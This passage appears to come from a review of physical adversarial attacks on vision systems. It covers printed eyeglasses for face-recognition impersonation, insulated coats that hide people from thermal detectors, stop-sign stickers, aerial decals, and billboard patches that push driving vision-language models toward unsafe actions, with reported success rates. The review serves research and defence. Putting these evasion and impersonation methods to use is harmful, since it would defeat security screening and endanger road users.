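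This would be a cheap way to show a driver one sign and a camera another, but the geometry is difficult on a road. With the lenses they used, the two lines of sight must differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. If the sign is level with the driver's eyes and the camera is a metre lower, the car must be between about 2.1 and 4.5 metres from the sign. At ten metres, the difference is less than six degrees. Lenses with a narrower angle would work from farther away, but the attacker would have to match them to the car and the distance. Where the driver and camera have practically the same view, the attacker again needs the model to make an error.

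### Passing for someone else

Face recognition at a door is a clearer case of an attacker needing a specific output, because covering the camera or the face normally leaves the door shut. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed colours for the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, printed them on glossy paper for about $0.22 and attached the printouts to real frames. Three of the researchers wore the glasses. The attack was white-box, and computing a pattern could take over four hours on a laptop.

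They tested two networks, one that recognised ten people and one that recognised 143. Each wearer tried to pass as one randomly chosen person on each network. The last column of the table counts a match only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold that an operator might reasonably set.

| Wearer | Target | People known to the network | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
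| A | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | Wearer C | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C | Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| B | Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

Success depended heavily on who the attacker was and whom they were impersonating. An attacker may find no glasses that let them pass as one particular person, but they have a much better chance if they can choose among many authorised people. The conditions also favoured the attacker, with a fixed distance, a neutral expression and a room without exterior windows.

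Gilmer and colleagues object that an attacker at such a checkpoint would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard. Because face recognition makes mistakes, the guard may have instructions to compare the person at the door with the picture the system returns. The network identified Wearer A, a 41-year-old man, as Milla Jovovich, so a guard who looked at the returned picture would stop him immediately. However, Gilmer and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain a convincing disguise as the right person, which presumably costs far more than the glasses.

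If the guard never looks at the returned picture, the attacker only has to look like an ordinary person with an uncovered face. Glasses achieve that better than a printed mask or a photograph held up to the camera. Sharif and colleagues designed their glasses for this kind of situation, although they did not test whether observers would find them unremarkable. An attacker could avoid that question by using infrared light. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device whose light people nearby cannot see, and reports that attackers could find a feasible infrared pattern in over 70% of cases on a large dataset.

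When there is no guard, neither the objection about fooling the guard nor the argument for being inconspicuous applies. Gilmer and colleagues class this as a setting in which the attacker may present anything. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attackers had fooled face recognition with 3D-printed masks and photographs from social networks. They answer that such attacks are conspicuous and that liveness detection, which checks for a real face in front of the camera, can largely stop them. Only the point about liveness detection still matters at an unattended door. A living person wearing printed glasses might well pass a liveness check, but Sharif and colleagues ran their networks on photographs and did not include such a check.

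The attacker may not need full knowledge of the model either. The team also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internals they could not inspect, by submitting altered images and using the answers to improve them. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries depending on the pair. The team used only digital images for these attacks and did not print the glasses. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) later worked on eyeglasses for both impersonation and evasion in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, and claimed improvements on the earlier designs.

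### Avoiding recognition or detection

A person who wants to avoid recognition usually doesn't need a specific output. In the 2016 tests, the printed glasses prevented correct recognition in 80% to 100% of images, although wearer C, who never fooled the ten-person network with the normal frames, needed larger ones. The researchers suspect this was because he was the only person in the network's training data who wore glasses.

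Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people on a banned list who want to get any one member into an area. Cameras look for their faces, and guards who don't know them insist that faces stay visible, so a hood or mask would fail. The group can send whichever member the system recognises least reliably, and that person can wear any disguise that looks natural. The case for designed glasses over a wig or ordinary glasses is weak here. Sharif and colleagues compared their printed frames with bare faces, and when they added randomly coloured glasses to pictures submitted to Face++, several pictures escaped recognition immediately. If nobody is watching and the system raises no alarm about covered faces, a hood or mask is enough.

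Avoiding detection entirely is harder, because a person detector detects bodies and a mask doesn't hide one. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside an ordinary-looking coat to defeat detectors that use thermal cameras. Each square blocks body heat and appears black in a thermal image. They chose where to put the squares by simulating a person in the coat from all sides and adjusting the positions to lower the detector's score.

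In the physical tests, the team filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera and took 6,000 images from the videos. The designers had full access to the detector, YOLOv9.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Squares in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Squares in designed positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

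This is stronger evidence for design than the glasses provide, because the coat with randomly placed squares carries the same amount of the same material. Covering more of the body didn't help either. In simulation, success fell slightly when the team increased the number of squares from 36 to 60, and their earlier work found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. A likely explanation is that a uniformly dark figure still has the outline of a person.

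The coat is most useful at an unattended site where the alarm depends on the thermal detector and the intruder has to cross open ground. Disabling the camera might itself trigger an alarm. However, anyone watching the thermal video would still see a human figure with dark squares on it. If guards patrol a site where nobody should be, they will see a person in a coat, so an intruder can defeat both the guards and the cameras only by staying out of view. On a public street, the coat attracts less attention than a mask, but a report that a person is present seldom matters there.

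Crossing open ground also takes time, so the wearer has to go undetected in many frames. If the detector missed the wearer in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, the wearer would have about an 11% chance of escaping detection in ten consecutive frames. Real errors probably cluster by pose and distance, which could make a particular crossing much safer or much riskier. The pattern also fades in hot weather, because above about 30°C the squares approach body temperature. An intruder who can take a route behind a wall avoids both problems.

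### The simplest means for each goal

The table assumes that the attacker can find a pattern that works on the target, which the results above show is far from certain.

| Goal | Simplest adequate means | When a designed pattern wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign from every car | Cover or remove it | People must still be able to read the sign |
| Hide a sign from one chosen car | Hold a board in front of it briefly | The attacker has a line of sight but can't reach the sign, the light is dim, and a board would alert someone |
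| Make a car read a chosen sign | Put up a counterfeit | People must not notice a sign, and a picture of one would also arouse suspicion |
| Show people and a camera different things | Use a difference in viewing angle or in sensitivity to infrared | People and the camera have practically the same view |
| Keep an effect going for weeks | Replace the cover whenever someone removes it | Each visit carries a serious risk of discovery, and people overlook the pattern |
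| Pass as an authorised person, with a guard who compares faces | Wear a prosthetic disguise | Practically never, because the guard would also have to accept the match |
| Pass as an authorised person, with no guard | Use a photograph or a mask | A liveness check rejects both but accepts a real face with the pattern |
| Avoid face recognition, with guards present | Wear an ordinary disguise with the face visible | The system still recognises people in ordinary disguises |
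| Avoid face recognition, with nobody watching | Wear a hood or a mask | The system raises an alarm when it finds a covered face |
| Avoid a person detector | Stay out of view | There is no hidden route, and nobody is watching the site or the video |

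## What the attacker may change and can physically change

An attacker with a good reason to design a pattern is still limited in how they can change the scene. Some changes would defeat the attacker's purpose, such as stickers that hide the word "STOP" when drivers must still be able to read it. Others are physically impossible because no printer can produce the colour or the attacker can't reach the surface.

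### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues define five action spaces, which differ in whether the attacker must start with a particular object and in what conditions the result must meet. Some of the physical examples below are theirs, and the others are added for illustration.

| Action space | Starting point | What must be true of the result | Physical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Nobody can tell it from the original | A tint on one particular stop sign, too faint to spot even beside a clean sign |
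| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The original content survives, however obvious the change | Large stickers on one particular stop sign that drivers can still read |
| Non-suspicious input | Not needed | A person would take it for a real input | A disguise that leaves the face visible, worn past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Not needed | It carries a required kind of content | A parcel packed to get any working knife past a scanner's model |
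| Unconstrained input | Not needed | Nothing | Whatever a thief holds up to a stolen phone that unlocks by face |

Piracy is a clear example of content preservation. A pirate who wants to stream a particular boxing match past copyright-matching software may crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. The viewers notice, but they are on the pirate's side and only want to follow the fight. Someone who posts a compromising photograph to harass a particular person also has to preserve its content. The people who see the photograph are neutral, whereas a guard at a door is working against the attacker.

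Content-preserving and content-constrained attacks differ in how specific the content must be. A smuggler who must deliver a particular antique sword has to work with its shape, while one who can deliver any blade can look for the shape that the scanner's model is worst at detecting.

The five spaces cannot be ranked on a single scale from strict to loose, because neither the non-suspicious nor the content-constrained space contains the other. An ordinary-looking parcel may contain no knife, and a parcel with a knife may look very odd. Some spaces do contain others, since an undetectable change also preserves the content, and the unconstrained space includes the other four.

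### Given and chosen starting points

When the attacker is given a starting point, Gilmer and colleagues model it as a random draw from the data the system normally sees. When the attacker can build an input from scratch, the idea of a starting point may not be useful. A person in disguise starts with an undisguised face, but that face matters only if the defender saw it before the person put on the disguise.

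Other attackers must use an existing object but can choose which one. The usual measure of robustness understates what they can do, because it averages over given starting points. Suppose that an allowed change exists for a fraction $q$ of stop signs. An attacker who is assigned a sign at random succeeds with probability $q$ at best. If the signs are independent, an attacker who can pick from $n$ of them finds at least one that works with probability

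$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5% and 50 signs to choose from, the chance that at least one works is about 92%. The attacker also has to find out which sign works, perhaps by testing photographs on a copy of the model. Signs of one design probably share many weaknesses and strengths, so the real advantage of choosing would be smaller.

### Why a norm bound fits none of the five

Gilmer and colleagues consider the indistinguishable space the closest match for the norm bounds in most defence papers, since a small enough change in pixel values is invisible. The match is still poor, because shifting an image by one pixel is also invisible but can change many pixel values by more than the bound allows.

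Suppose a picture is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with a black left half (value 0) and a white right half (value 1). Shifting the picture one pixel to the right turns 100 pixels along the boundary from white to black. Painting a black ten-by-ten-pixel square in the middle of the white half also turns 100 pixels from white to black.

| Change | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_0$ | What a viewer sees |
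|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 1 | 10 | 100 | Practically nothing |
| Black square | 1 | 10 | 100 | An obvious black square |

No bound in any of these norms can allow the shift but forbid the square. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar demonstration with photographs, in which pictures at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original look very different from one another. Raising $\varepsilon$ doesn't solve the problem, because the larger bound still allows both obvious and barely visible changes.

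For content-preserving changes, the same norm bound can exclude changes that preserve the content and allow changes that alter it. A match filmed from a television screen is far from the original video in any norm, yet viewers can still follow it. Altering a few pixels might turn one digit on a distant speed-limit sign into another, which may also change the correct answer. In the other three spaces, there may be no original image to measure a distance from.

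A limit on the size of pixel changes may not restrict a physical attack much either. Yuan and Zhang designed patches with a zero, low, medium or high penalty on their $\ell_2$ size, then tested them in reconstructed scenes. All four versions worked over much the same range of distances and angles. A penalty only discourages large changes, so a strict bound might still have stopped the attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and as of July 2018 they had found no compelling example. A subtle change is easier to deny and can be used for longer, but an attacker who can't find an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one or a different starting point. Some attacks on face recognition use infrared light, which comes close to an invisible physical change. Even then, the attacker only has to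 look ordinary to the people nearby, which is the weaker requirement of a non-suspicious input.

### What the attacker can build and the camera can see

Physical limits act as a second filter, whichever action space applies. Let $A$ be the set of changes that the rules allow, and $B$ the set of changes that the attacker can make and put in place. The reachable set is the overlap:

$$R = A \cap B$$

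If drivers must still be able to read a stop sign, covering it with a bag is in $B$ but not in $A$. A subtle repainting is in $A$, but it is not in $B$ if no available ink can match the colours. An admissible change is a member of $R$ that leaves the system's output wrong. One admissible change proves that an attack exists. To prove that a system is safe within these limits, a defender has to show that $R$ contains no admissible change, which a few failed attacks cannot show.

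The shape of the surface and the time on site both limit what an attacker can put up. A stiff decal on a truck must lie flat on one panel, so it cannot bridge the gap between the cab and the cargo bed. An attacker with ten seconds beside a sign might stick on one sheet but probably could not align several pieces.

The printer and the material limit which colours an attacker can produce. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this limit by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning the result. The median gap between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on a scale where 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice. The average vividness of the colours fell by about 46%.

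Distance removes fine detail. If a square pattern has $R_t$ printed dots along each side and measures $s$ metres across, and each camera pixel covers $g$ metres of the surface, then each pixel spans

$$\rho = \frac{R_t\, g}{s}$$

dots in each direction. Shrestha and colleagues used 256 dots across two metres, with a camera pixel covering 5.6 centimetres, which gives a $\rho$ of about 7. The camera therefore sees the decal as roughly 36 by 36 pixels, and any detail much finer than a pixel blurs away. A steep viewing angle squeezes the pattern further in one direction. Rain, fog and poor light can also hide detail, but neither Shrestha and colleagues nor Yuan and Zhang tested bad weather.

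### The dispute over detectors, 2017–2018

An early dispute over stop signs depended on the difference between one pattern failing and every pattern the attacker could physically make failing. Lu and colleagues found that the altered signs from the 2017 road-sign study did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. They gave no frame counts and considered the effect too strong to need significance testing.

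Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. The classifiers in the earlier study received each sign already cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. They argued that accurate cropping and resizing would largely remove the effects of distance and slant. A detector seldom places its box exactly, so the pattern's position within the box may vary. The detector can also use the area around the sign, and each YOLO prediction was based on at least 64 by 64 pixels.

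Researchers soon designed patterns for detectors too. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) described stickers made to fool YOLOv2. In one video, YOLOv2 detected the stop sign only when the camera was close. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reported frame counts for a similar attack.

They changed the design method in three ways. YOLOv2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so it can detect a stop sign in any of 1,805 boxes. The new loss was the highest stop-sign probability across those boxes, and the attacker had to push that probability below the detection threshold. They also placed and rotated the sign at random during design, because their first patterns had failed when the sign moved within the picture. Finally, they replaced the norm penalty with one on differences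 between neighbouring pixels, because the norm penalty had produced pixelated patterns that worked less well from farther away.

The team tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster that covered the whole face of the sign. To place the stickers, they printed a full-sized sign, cut out the two rectangles and used the rest as a stencil on a real sign. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

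| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who had tested patterns designed to make a classifier mislabel a cropped sign. The attacker designed the new patterns to hide a sign from YOLOv2, with full knowledge of that model. The stickers were much less effective outdoors against Faster R-CNN, which the attacker had not used to design them.

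The 2017 drive-by tests also began farther from the sign, at about 250 feet, whereas Eykholt and colleagues began recording at 30 feet. They noticed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could blur the pattern until the attack failed. They gave no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed the same way, so ordinary errors may account for some of the missed frames.

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* points out that the targets were general-purpose detectors, for which "stop sign" is one of many object classes. The tests showed that a physical pattern can fool a detector, but they did not cover dedicated traffic-sign systems.

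### Decals seen from above

Shrestha and colleagues studied how much less effective an attack becomes as its limits tighten. Their attacker sticks a flat decal on top of a vehicle so that a model processing images from a drone or aircraft misses the vehicle. The attacker has full knowledge of one detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image. The study also tested whether the attack transfers to nine other models. The main tests used a computer-rendered city, with seven vehicles for designing the decals and three others for testing them.

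The team defined five levels of constraint, each of which keeps all the limits of the level before it.

| Level | Limit added | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any pixel values are allowed |
| 1 | Detail | The pattern must be coarse enough for the camera to resolve |
| 2 | Smoothness | Colour must be nearly flat between the edges of a reference design |
| 3 | Palette | Colours must come from a list of inks |
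| 4 | Appearance | Colours must stay close to those of the reference design |

With a 1.2-metre decal and the same design effort, success against the known segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, fell from 4.2% at level 0 to 0.1% at level 4. The number of values the attacker could set independently fell from 196,608 to 378. The comparison covers only the two ends of the scale, so we cannot tell from it which limit reduced success the most. A two-metre decal seen from almost directly above succeeded 55.5% of the time without limits and 22.3% at level 4, even though the level 4 version had twice as many design steps. Other settings also differed between those two runs.

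The choice of colours had a less predictable effect. The team designed pairs of two-metre level-4 decals that matched in all seventeen recorded settings except the ink list. One list contained evenly spaced screen colours, and the other came from the printed chart. The success rates in the table are averages over three design runs, and the last column gives the rate for the reference design, which contains no attack.

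| Model | Screen colours | Printer's colours | Reference design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, searching for "a car" (segmentation) | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

If one set of changes lies inside another, the best attack in the smaller set can't beat the best in the larger one. When a system seems to withstand a strictly more powerful attacker better than a weaker one, Gilmer and colleagues call the result "hardness inversion" and take it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, for instance because the search for an attack got stuck. The decal result shows that limiting an attack to printable colours need not weaken it. It isn't a strict case of hardness inversion, though, because some of the printer's colours are not among the screen colours,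 and the attacker designed against only two of the models. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against SegFormer-B0, so the choice of hues mattered a great deal.

The reference design, a control, accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against the detectors, because any object on the roof makes some vehicles harder to detect. No attack on a detector in the main comparison beat it by more than 2.6 percentage points.

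Viewing position also had a large effect. Against SegFormer-B0, the decal in the printer's colours succeeded in 28.9% of views within 10 degrees of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. In near-vertical views, the success rate fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. The rate varied less with the time of day, between 10.8% and 17.4%.

Another limit is that one decal has to work in every view. On 24 test pictures, a single printable decal succeeded 41.7% of the time, and a single decal with unrestricted pixels succeeded 58.3% of the time. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable decal for each picture, all 24 succeeded. They treat that 100% success rate as an upper bound, because no attacker could swap decals as a drone flies past.

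For the physical test, they printed small decals, put them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without the decal. A smaller vehicle photographed from proportionally closer fills the same number of pixels, so the pictures could stand in for views from 20 to 49 metres up. None of the 21 attacks in that range succeeded. With no successes in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

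$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 13.3% for 21 trials. The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12.1%, so the test is too small to show that the real decal works less well than the simulated one. Moreover, the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counted as one trial, the bound would rise to about 35%.

### Patches seen from many positions

Yuan and Zhang's printed patches often worked within three metres, but beyond that they produced the attacker's label in only 24.70% of nearly head-on photographs and 20.24% of those taken at 15 to 45 degrees. Simulations in the team's reconstructed scenes gave rates of 42.17% and 34.79%, so they overestimated the attack's success at these distances.

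They then ran a larger test without printing the patches, using reconstructions of 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They optimised each patch around one view and rendered 2,457 views per scene, varying the camera's direction, position and zoom. For attacks that could succeed through ordinary errors, they subtracted the failure rate on the clean object. Targeted attacks worked best near the view used for optimisation and usually weakened quickly away from it. Tilting the camera sideways mattered less, because the patch kept nearly the same shape and size in the image.

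In the driving scenes, the attacks were meant to hide signs from two detectors, and their effect was more uneven. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the view of the sign can become more oblique when the camera moves one way but not the other. The two detectors also failed in different parts of the approach, so an attacker who knows the road but not the detector can't be sure where the patch will work.

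Larger patches generally succeeded more often but still failed at steep angles and unfavourable distances, and round patches performed much like square ones. Varying the weight of the penalty on hard-to-print colours from zero to five times its normal value barely changed where a patch worked. Like the decal study, this result suggests that an attacker may lose little by keeping to printable colours. But these patches were rendered, so the comparison does not show how a patch with unprintable colours would perform after printing.

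The driving results are also less certain than the tests with real objects. Yuan and Zhang checked their method against prints at close range, where the two agreed best, but a car has to respond to a sign from much farther away. They did not test changes in lighting, shadows or motion blur.

### Patches confined to advertising panels

The attacker may be unable to touch the sign or vehicle. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) places patches only on bus-shelter panels and roadside billboards. An attacker might print the patch or take over a digital display, and the second method would not require a visit to the site. The patches targeted three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which use camera images to recommend driving actions in words.

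The team tested the patches in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating while someone is crossing. The patch takes up 5% to 7% of the picture's width when the car is ten metres from the crossing. In the other scenario, a billboard beside a motorway is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier. The attacker designs each patch without access to the model's internals, using about 6,000 queries.

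| Scenario | Success on the model used for the design | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 71.7% to 84.4% | 58.3% to 72.1% |
| Motorway | 73.9% to 85.7% | 61.7% to 74.3% |

These rates are high for a patch that touches neither the pedestrian nor the barrier. Fernandez and colleagues argue that a fixed panel makes the attack harder than free placement would, but they didn't test free placement, so the effect of the restriction is unknown. They also compared the patches only with scenes that had no patch, and not with an ordinary advertisement on the same panel. Their tests therefore can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of having any bright picture beside the road. The decal study found that the latter could be substantial for other models.

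Nothing in the test was printed, and each setting had only five runs per patch and model. The design process averaged over small shifts and changes in brightness and contrast, but not over changes in perspective and scale, which accounted for most of the benefit in Yuan and Zhang's tests. The simulated car did view the panel from changing positions, so the patches tolerated some movement, at least in rendered scenes.

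The restriction to panels limits where the attacker can put a picture but not what it looks like. Each patch began as random noise, and the design process encouraged smoothness and printable values but did not require the patch to look like a plausible advertisement. If the owner of the bus shelter would remove a panel of coloured noise, the attacker needs a non-suspicious input. Fernandez and colleagues did not measure how often such an input would succeed.

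## When a scene change alters the correct answer

A scene change counts only if it leaves the system's output wrong, and a large change can fail this test by making the new output right. If an attacker repaints a stop sign to look exactly like a speed-limit sign, a model that outputs "Speed Limit 45" has correctly described what the camera shows. The car may still drive into cross traffic, but the model may not be at fault.

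Research with norm bounds avoids altering the correct label by keeping changes small. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, explain that an attacker can't know the correct label of an altered image until people have looked at it. Anyone who makes a large change therefore has to argue that the old label still applies, which requires a standard for deciding which label is correct.

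### Three standards of correctness

The fact standard compares the output with what is in the scene, whether or not the camera can show it. The image standard compares the output with what a careful person would say on seeing the same image, which may be "I can't tell". The action standard compares what the system does with what it should do, given everything it can know from maps, other sensors and earlier frames.

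Suppose a bag fully covers a stop sign and a model reports no stop sign. The model is wrong by the fact standard, because the sign is still under the bag. It has made no recognition error by the image standard, since a person looking at the same picture wouldn't see a stop sign either. Driving straight through may still be wrong by the action standard, because the junction is as dangerous as before and the car may have a map that records the sign or a clear view of the cross traffic. Training the sign recogniser on more pictures won't solve this, but a control system that can handle missing signs might.

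The table applies the standards to six scenes. Each row assumes a particular system output, because only a system's response to a scene can be an error.

| Scene | Assumed output | Fact standard | Image standard | Action standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a bag | No stop sign | Wrong: the sign is there | Right: no sign is visible | Driving through is wrong if the car can tell that it should stop |
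| Stop sign repainted blue, with "STOP" still legible | No stop sign | Wrong | Wrong: a person can read it | Driving through is wrong |
| Stop sign printed on a shirt | Stop sign | Wrong: it is clothing | Wrong if the image shows the shirt | Stopping for the print is wrong |
| Advertisement with a computed pattern | Stop sign | Wrong | Wrong: a person sees an advertisement | Braking is wrong |
| Convincing counterfeit stop sign on an open road | Stop sign | Wrong: no authority put it up | Right | Stopping is right unless the car has good evidence that the sign is false |
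| False lane lines that lead into oncoming traffic | The lane bends left | Wrong | Depends on how convincing the lines are | Following them is wrong if the car can detect the real lane or the traffic |

The shirt example shows why "the same image" must mean exactly the image the classifier receives. A person who sees the whole street will say that a pedestrian is wearing a picture of a stop sign, but someone who sees only a tight crop of the print, which is all that many sign classifiers receive, might reasonably say "stop sign". A classifier that gives that answer for the crop has made no error by the image standard, although the detector that passed it the crop may have.

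The action standard depends on the information available to the car, because otherwise the car would be at fault for failing to detect a perfect counterfeit. Some recognition errors are also harmless under this standard. A car that stops at a junction because its map shows a stop there has acted correctly, even if its camera missed the sign.

### Why a convincing counterfeit is a forgery

Under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition, a convincing counterfeit sign could count as an adversarial example, since someone designed it to cause a mistake and the output is wrong by the fact standard. It is better to call it a forgery, because the deception doesn't depend on any weakness in the model and a careful driver would make the same mistake. A model that rejected the counterfeit by its appearance would also have to reject genuine signs that look the same. If researchers counted forgeries as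 attacks on recognition, even a perfect recogniser would fail every time. Defences have to come from outside the image, such as a map of authorised signs or regular inspections.

In some cases it is hard to tell whether people would be deceived. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a drone system that searches for a car matching a description, in this case a Santa Cruz police patrol car. The system rejected both cars in the scene, an unmarked police car and a black civilian sports car, because it found no Santa Cruz police markings. After the team added the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to the sports car, the system accepted it and cited the lettering as its reason. This is an ordinary fake police car if the lettering would also convince a passer-by, but the model has made an error of its own if a passer-by would just see a sports car with words stuck on it. To find out, researchers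 would have to show people the picture.

### Rules for keeping the answer fixed

Researchers who allow large changes need some rule to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. Let $h(x)$ be the answer a careful person would give for image $x$, and $f(x)$ the model's output. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, state the aim as finding an altered image $x^*$ for which

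$$h(x^*) = h(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x)$$

A computer can't evaluate $h$, so they replaced the condition on it with one about colour. They described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (how bright it is). Their attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged. They justified this with research on "shape bias", the finding that people name new objects by shape more than by colour.

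The attack applies up to 1,000 random colour shifts to each picture and needs no knowledge of the model's internals. On small photographs in ten classes, it cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network trained to resist small pixel changes did hardly any better, at about 8%. Training on colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%.

Hosseini and Poovendran did not ask people to label the altered pictures. Their rule is plausible for those ten classes, because a green cat is still a cat, but it fails where the meaning depends on colour. On American roads, a flashing red light means stop and a flashing yellow light means proceed with caution, so a shift in hue can change the correct answer without changing any shape. The rule also excludes harmless changes. It forbids a shadow across a stop sign, because that alters brightness, and repainting only the pole,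 because that shifts some pixels and not others, although both leave the sign as easy to read as before.

Peng and colleagues proposed a rule that handles brightness differently. They define a structure pattern as the set of all pixels that share one grey level, and their attack changes the grey levels while keeping those sets together. For example, it can turn a white digit on black into a dark grey digit on light grey. Read literally, the rule also allows two greys so close that nobody can make out the digit, in which case $h$ becomes "I can't tell". It forbids moving the digit sideways by one pixel, even though people would still read the same digit.

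Hue shifts can also produce a purple road or a green face. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried to keep altered colours realistic by changing them only where an object could plausibly have had another colour. They used a network that colours black-and-white photographs and accepts hints about which colours to use where, and measured how uncertain its colour predictions were for each region. Its prediction that a road is grey is fairly certain, but an umbrella could be almost any colour. They gave the network the original colours as hints for the regions where its predictions were most certain, then adjusted the hints until a classifier mislabelled the recoloured photograph.

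Limiting the attacker to colours that a network is uncertain about does more to keep the picture realistic than to preserve the correct answer. The network is uncertain about a colour when the rest of the picture doesn't reveal it, and sometimes that colour is what a person needs to know. A black-and-white photograph of a single flashing light doesn't show whether the light is red or yellow, so the rule would let the attacker change it. The rule also discourages changes that don't affect the correct answer. When Bhattad and colleagues let the attack choose colours without hints, the grey road in one picture of a car turned blue, and the classifier labelled the picture a tench, a kind of fish. The picture looks unnatural, but the car is still plainly visible, so the label is still wrong.

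Their other attack borrows texture from another photograph, preferably one that resembles the picture being attacked. Texture can also determine the correct answer. Adding enough of a zebra's stripes to a white horse would make many people call it a zebra.

Nearly 600 online workers saw an original picture and an altered version for three seconds and chose the one that looked real. They chose the altered version almost as often as the original, 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes. But this test measures whether a picture looks like a photograph, not whether its correct label has stayed the same. If an alteration turns a horse into a convincing zebra, the classifier should no longer be expected to answer "horse".

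### Asking people after the change

Another approach is to let the attacker change anything and then ask people for the correct answer. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest like this, in which models decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. An attacker with full access to a model could submit any image, and at least three people would judge it. The attack would succeed only if they all agreed on one answer and the model confidently gave the other.

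A model could also abstain, which never counted as a mistake. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required each model to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures and get all of those labels right. A single confident mistake on an unambiguous image broke a defence. The proposal describes the rules but reports no results.

Besides naming the object, the judges had to check that the bird or bicycle was real, not a drawing, toy or sculpture, and that it filled at least half of the image with no part cut off or hidden. These conditions make $h$ about as reliable as it can be, and they rule out nearly every case in which the model's answer might be defensible.

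The contest's rules also exclude much of what a camera records on a street, such as a bicycle behind a lamp post, which is still obviously a bicycle. A similar contest for road signs would reject a stop sign with stickers on it, because the stickers hide part of the sign, and any sign that was still far away. It would also exclude prints on shirts and pictures in advertisements, although a car has to handle both. A model that won such a contest could still fail on all of these.

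The conditions can also admit wrong cases, though less often. A decoy duck that fooled every judge would qualify as a live bird, so unanimous agreement establishes $h$ but not what the object actually is. This hardly matters when the only choices are "bird" and "bicycle", since "bicycle" is wrong for a decoy too. It would matter if the question were whether a road sign is genuine.

Letting a model abstain freely is also harder to defend outside a contest, because a car has to do something while its sign reader abstains. If it stops in the road, that is what the protesters who put cones on robotaxis in San Francisco wanted. Abstaining is safe by the image standard, but its safety by the action standard depends on the rest of the system.

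### When the answer changes and the output does not

The rules about colour, brightness and texture are meant for attacks that change the model's output while the correct answer stays the same. The opposite can also happen. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an altered image an invariance-based adversarial example if

$$h(x^*) \neq h(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^*) = f(x)$$

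When a scene change alters the correct answer but the model's answer stays the same, the model is too insensitive to something that matters. To show how far this can go, researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards, so that a full set of its internal values determines an image. Only some of those values affect the label. They combined the values that affect the label from one photograph with all the others from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The researchers found the same weakness in a standard network by adjusting an image step by step.

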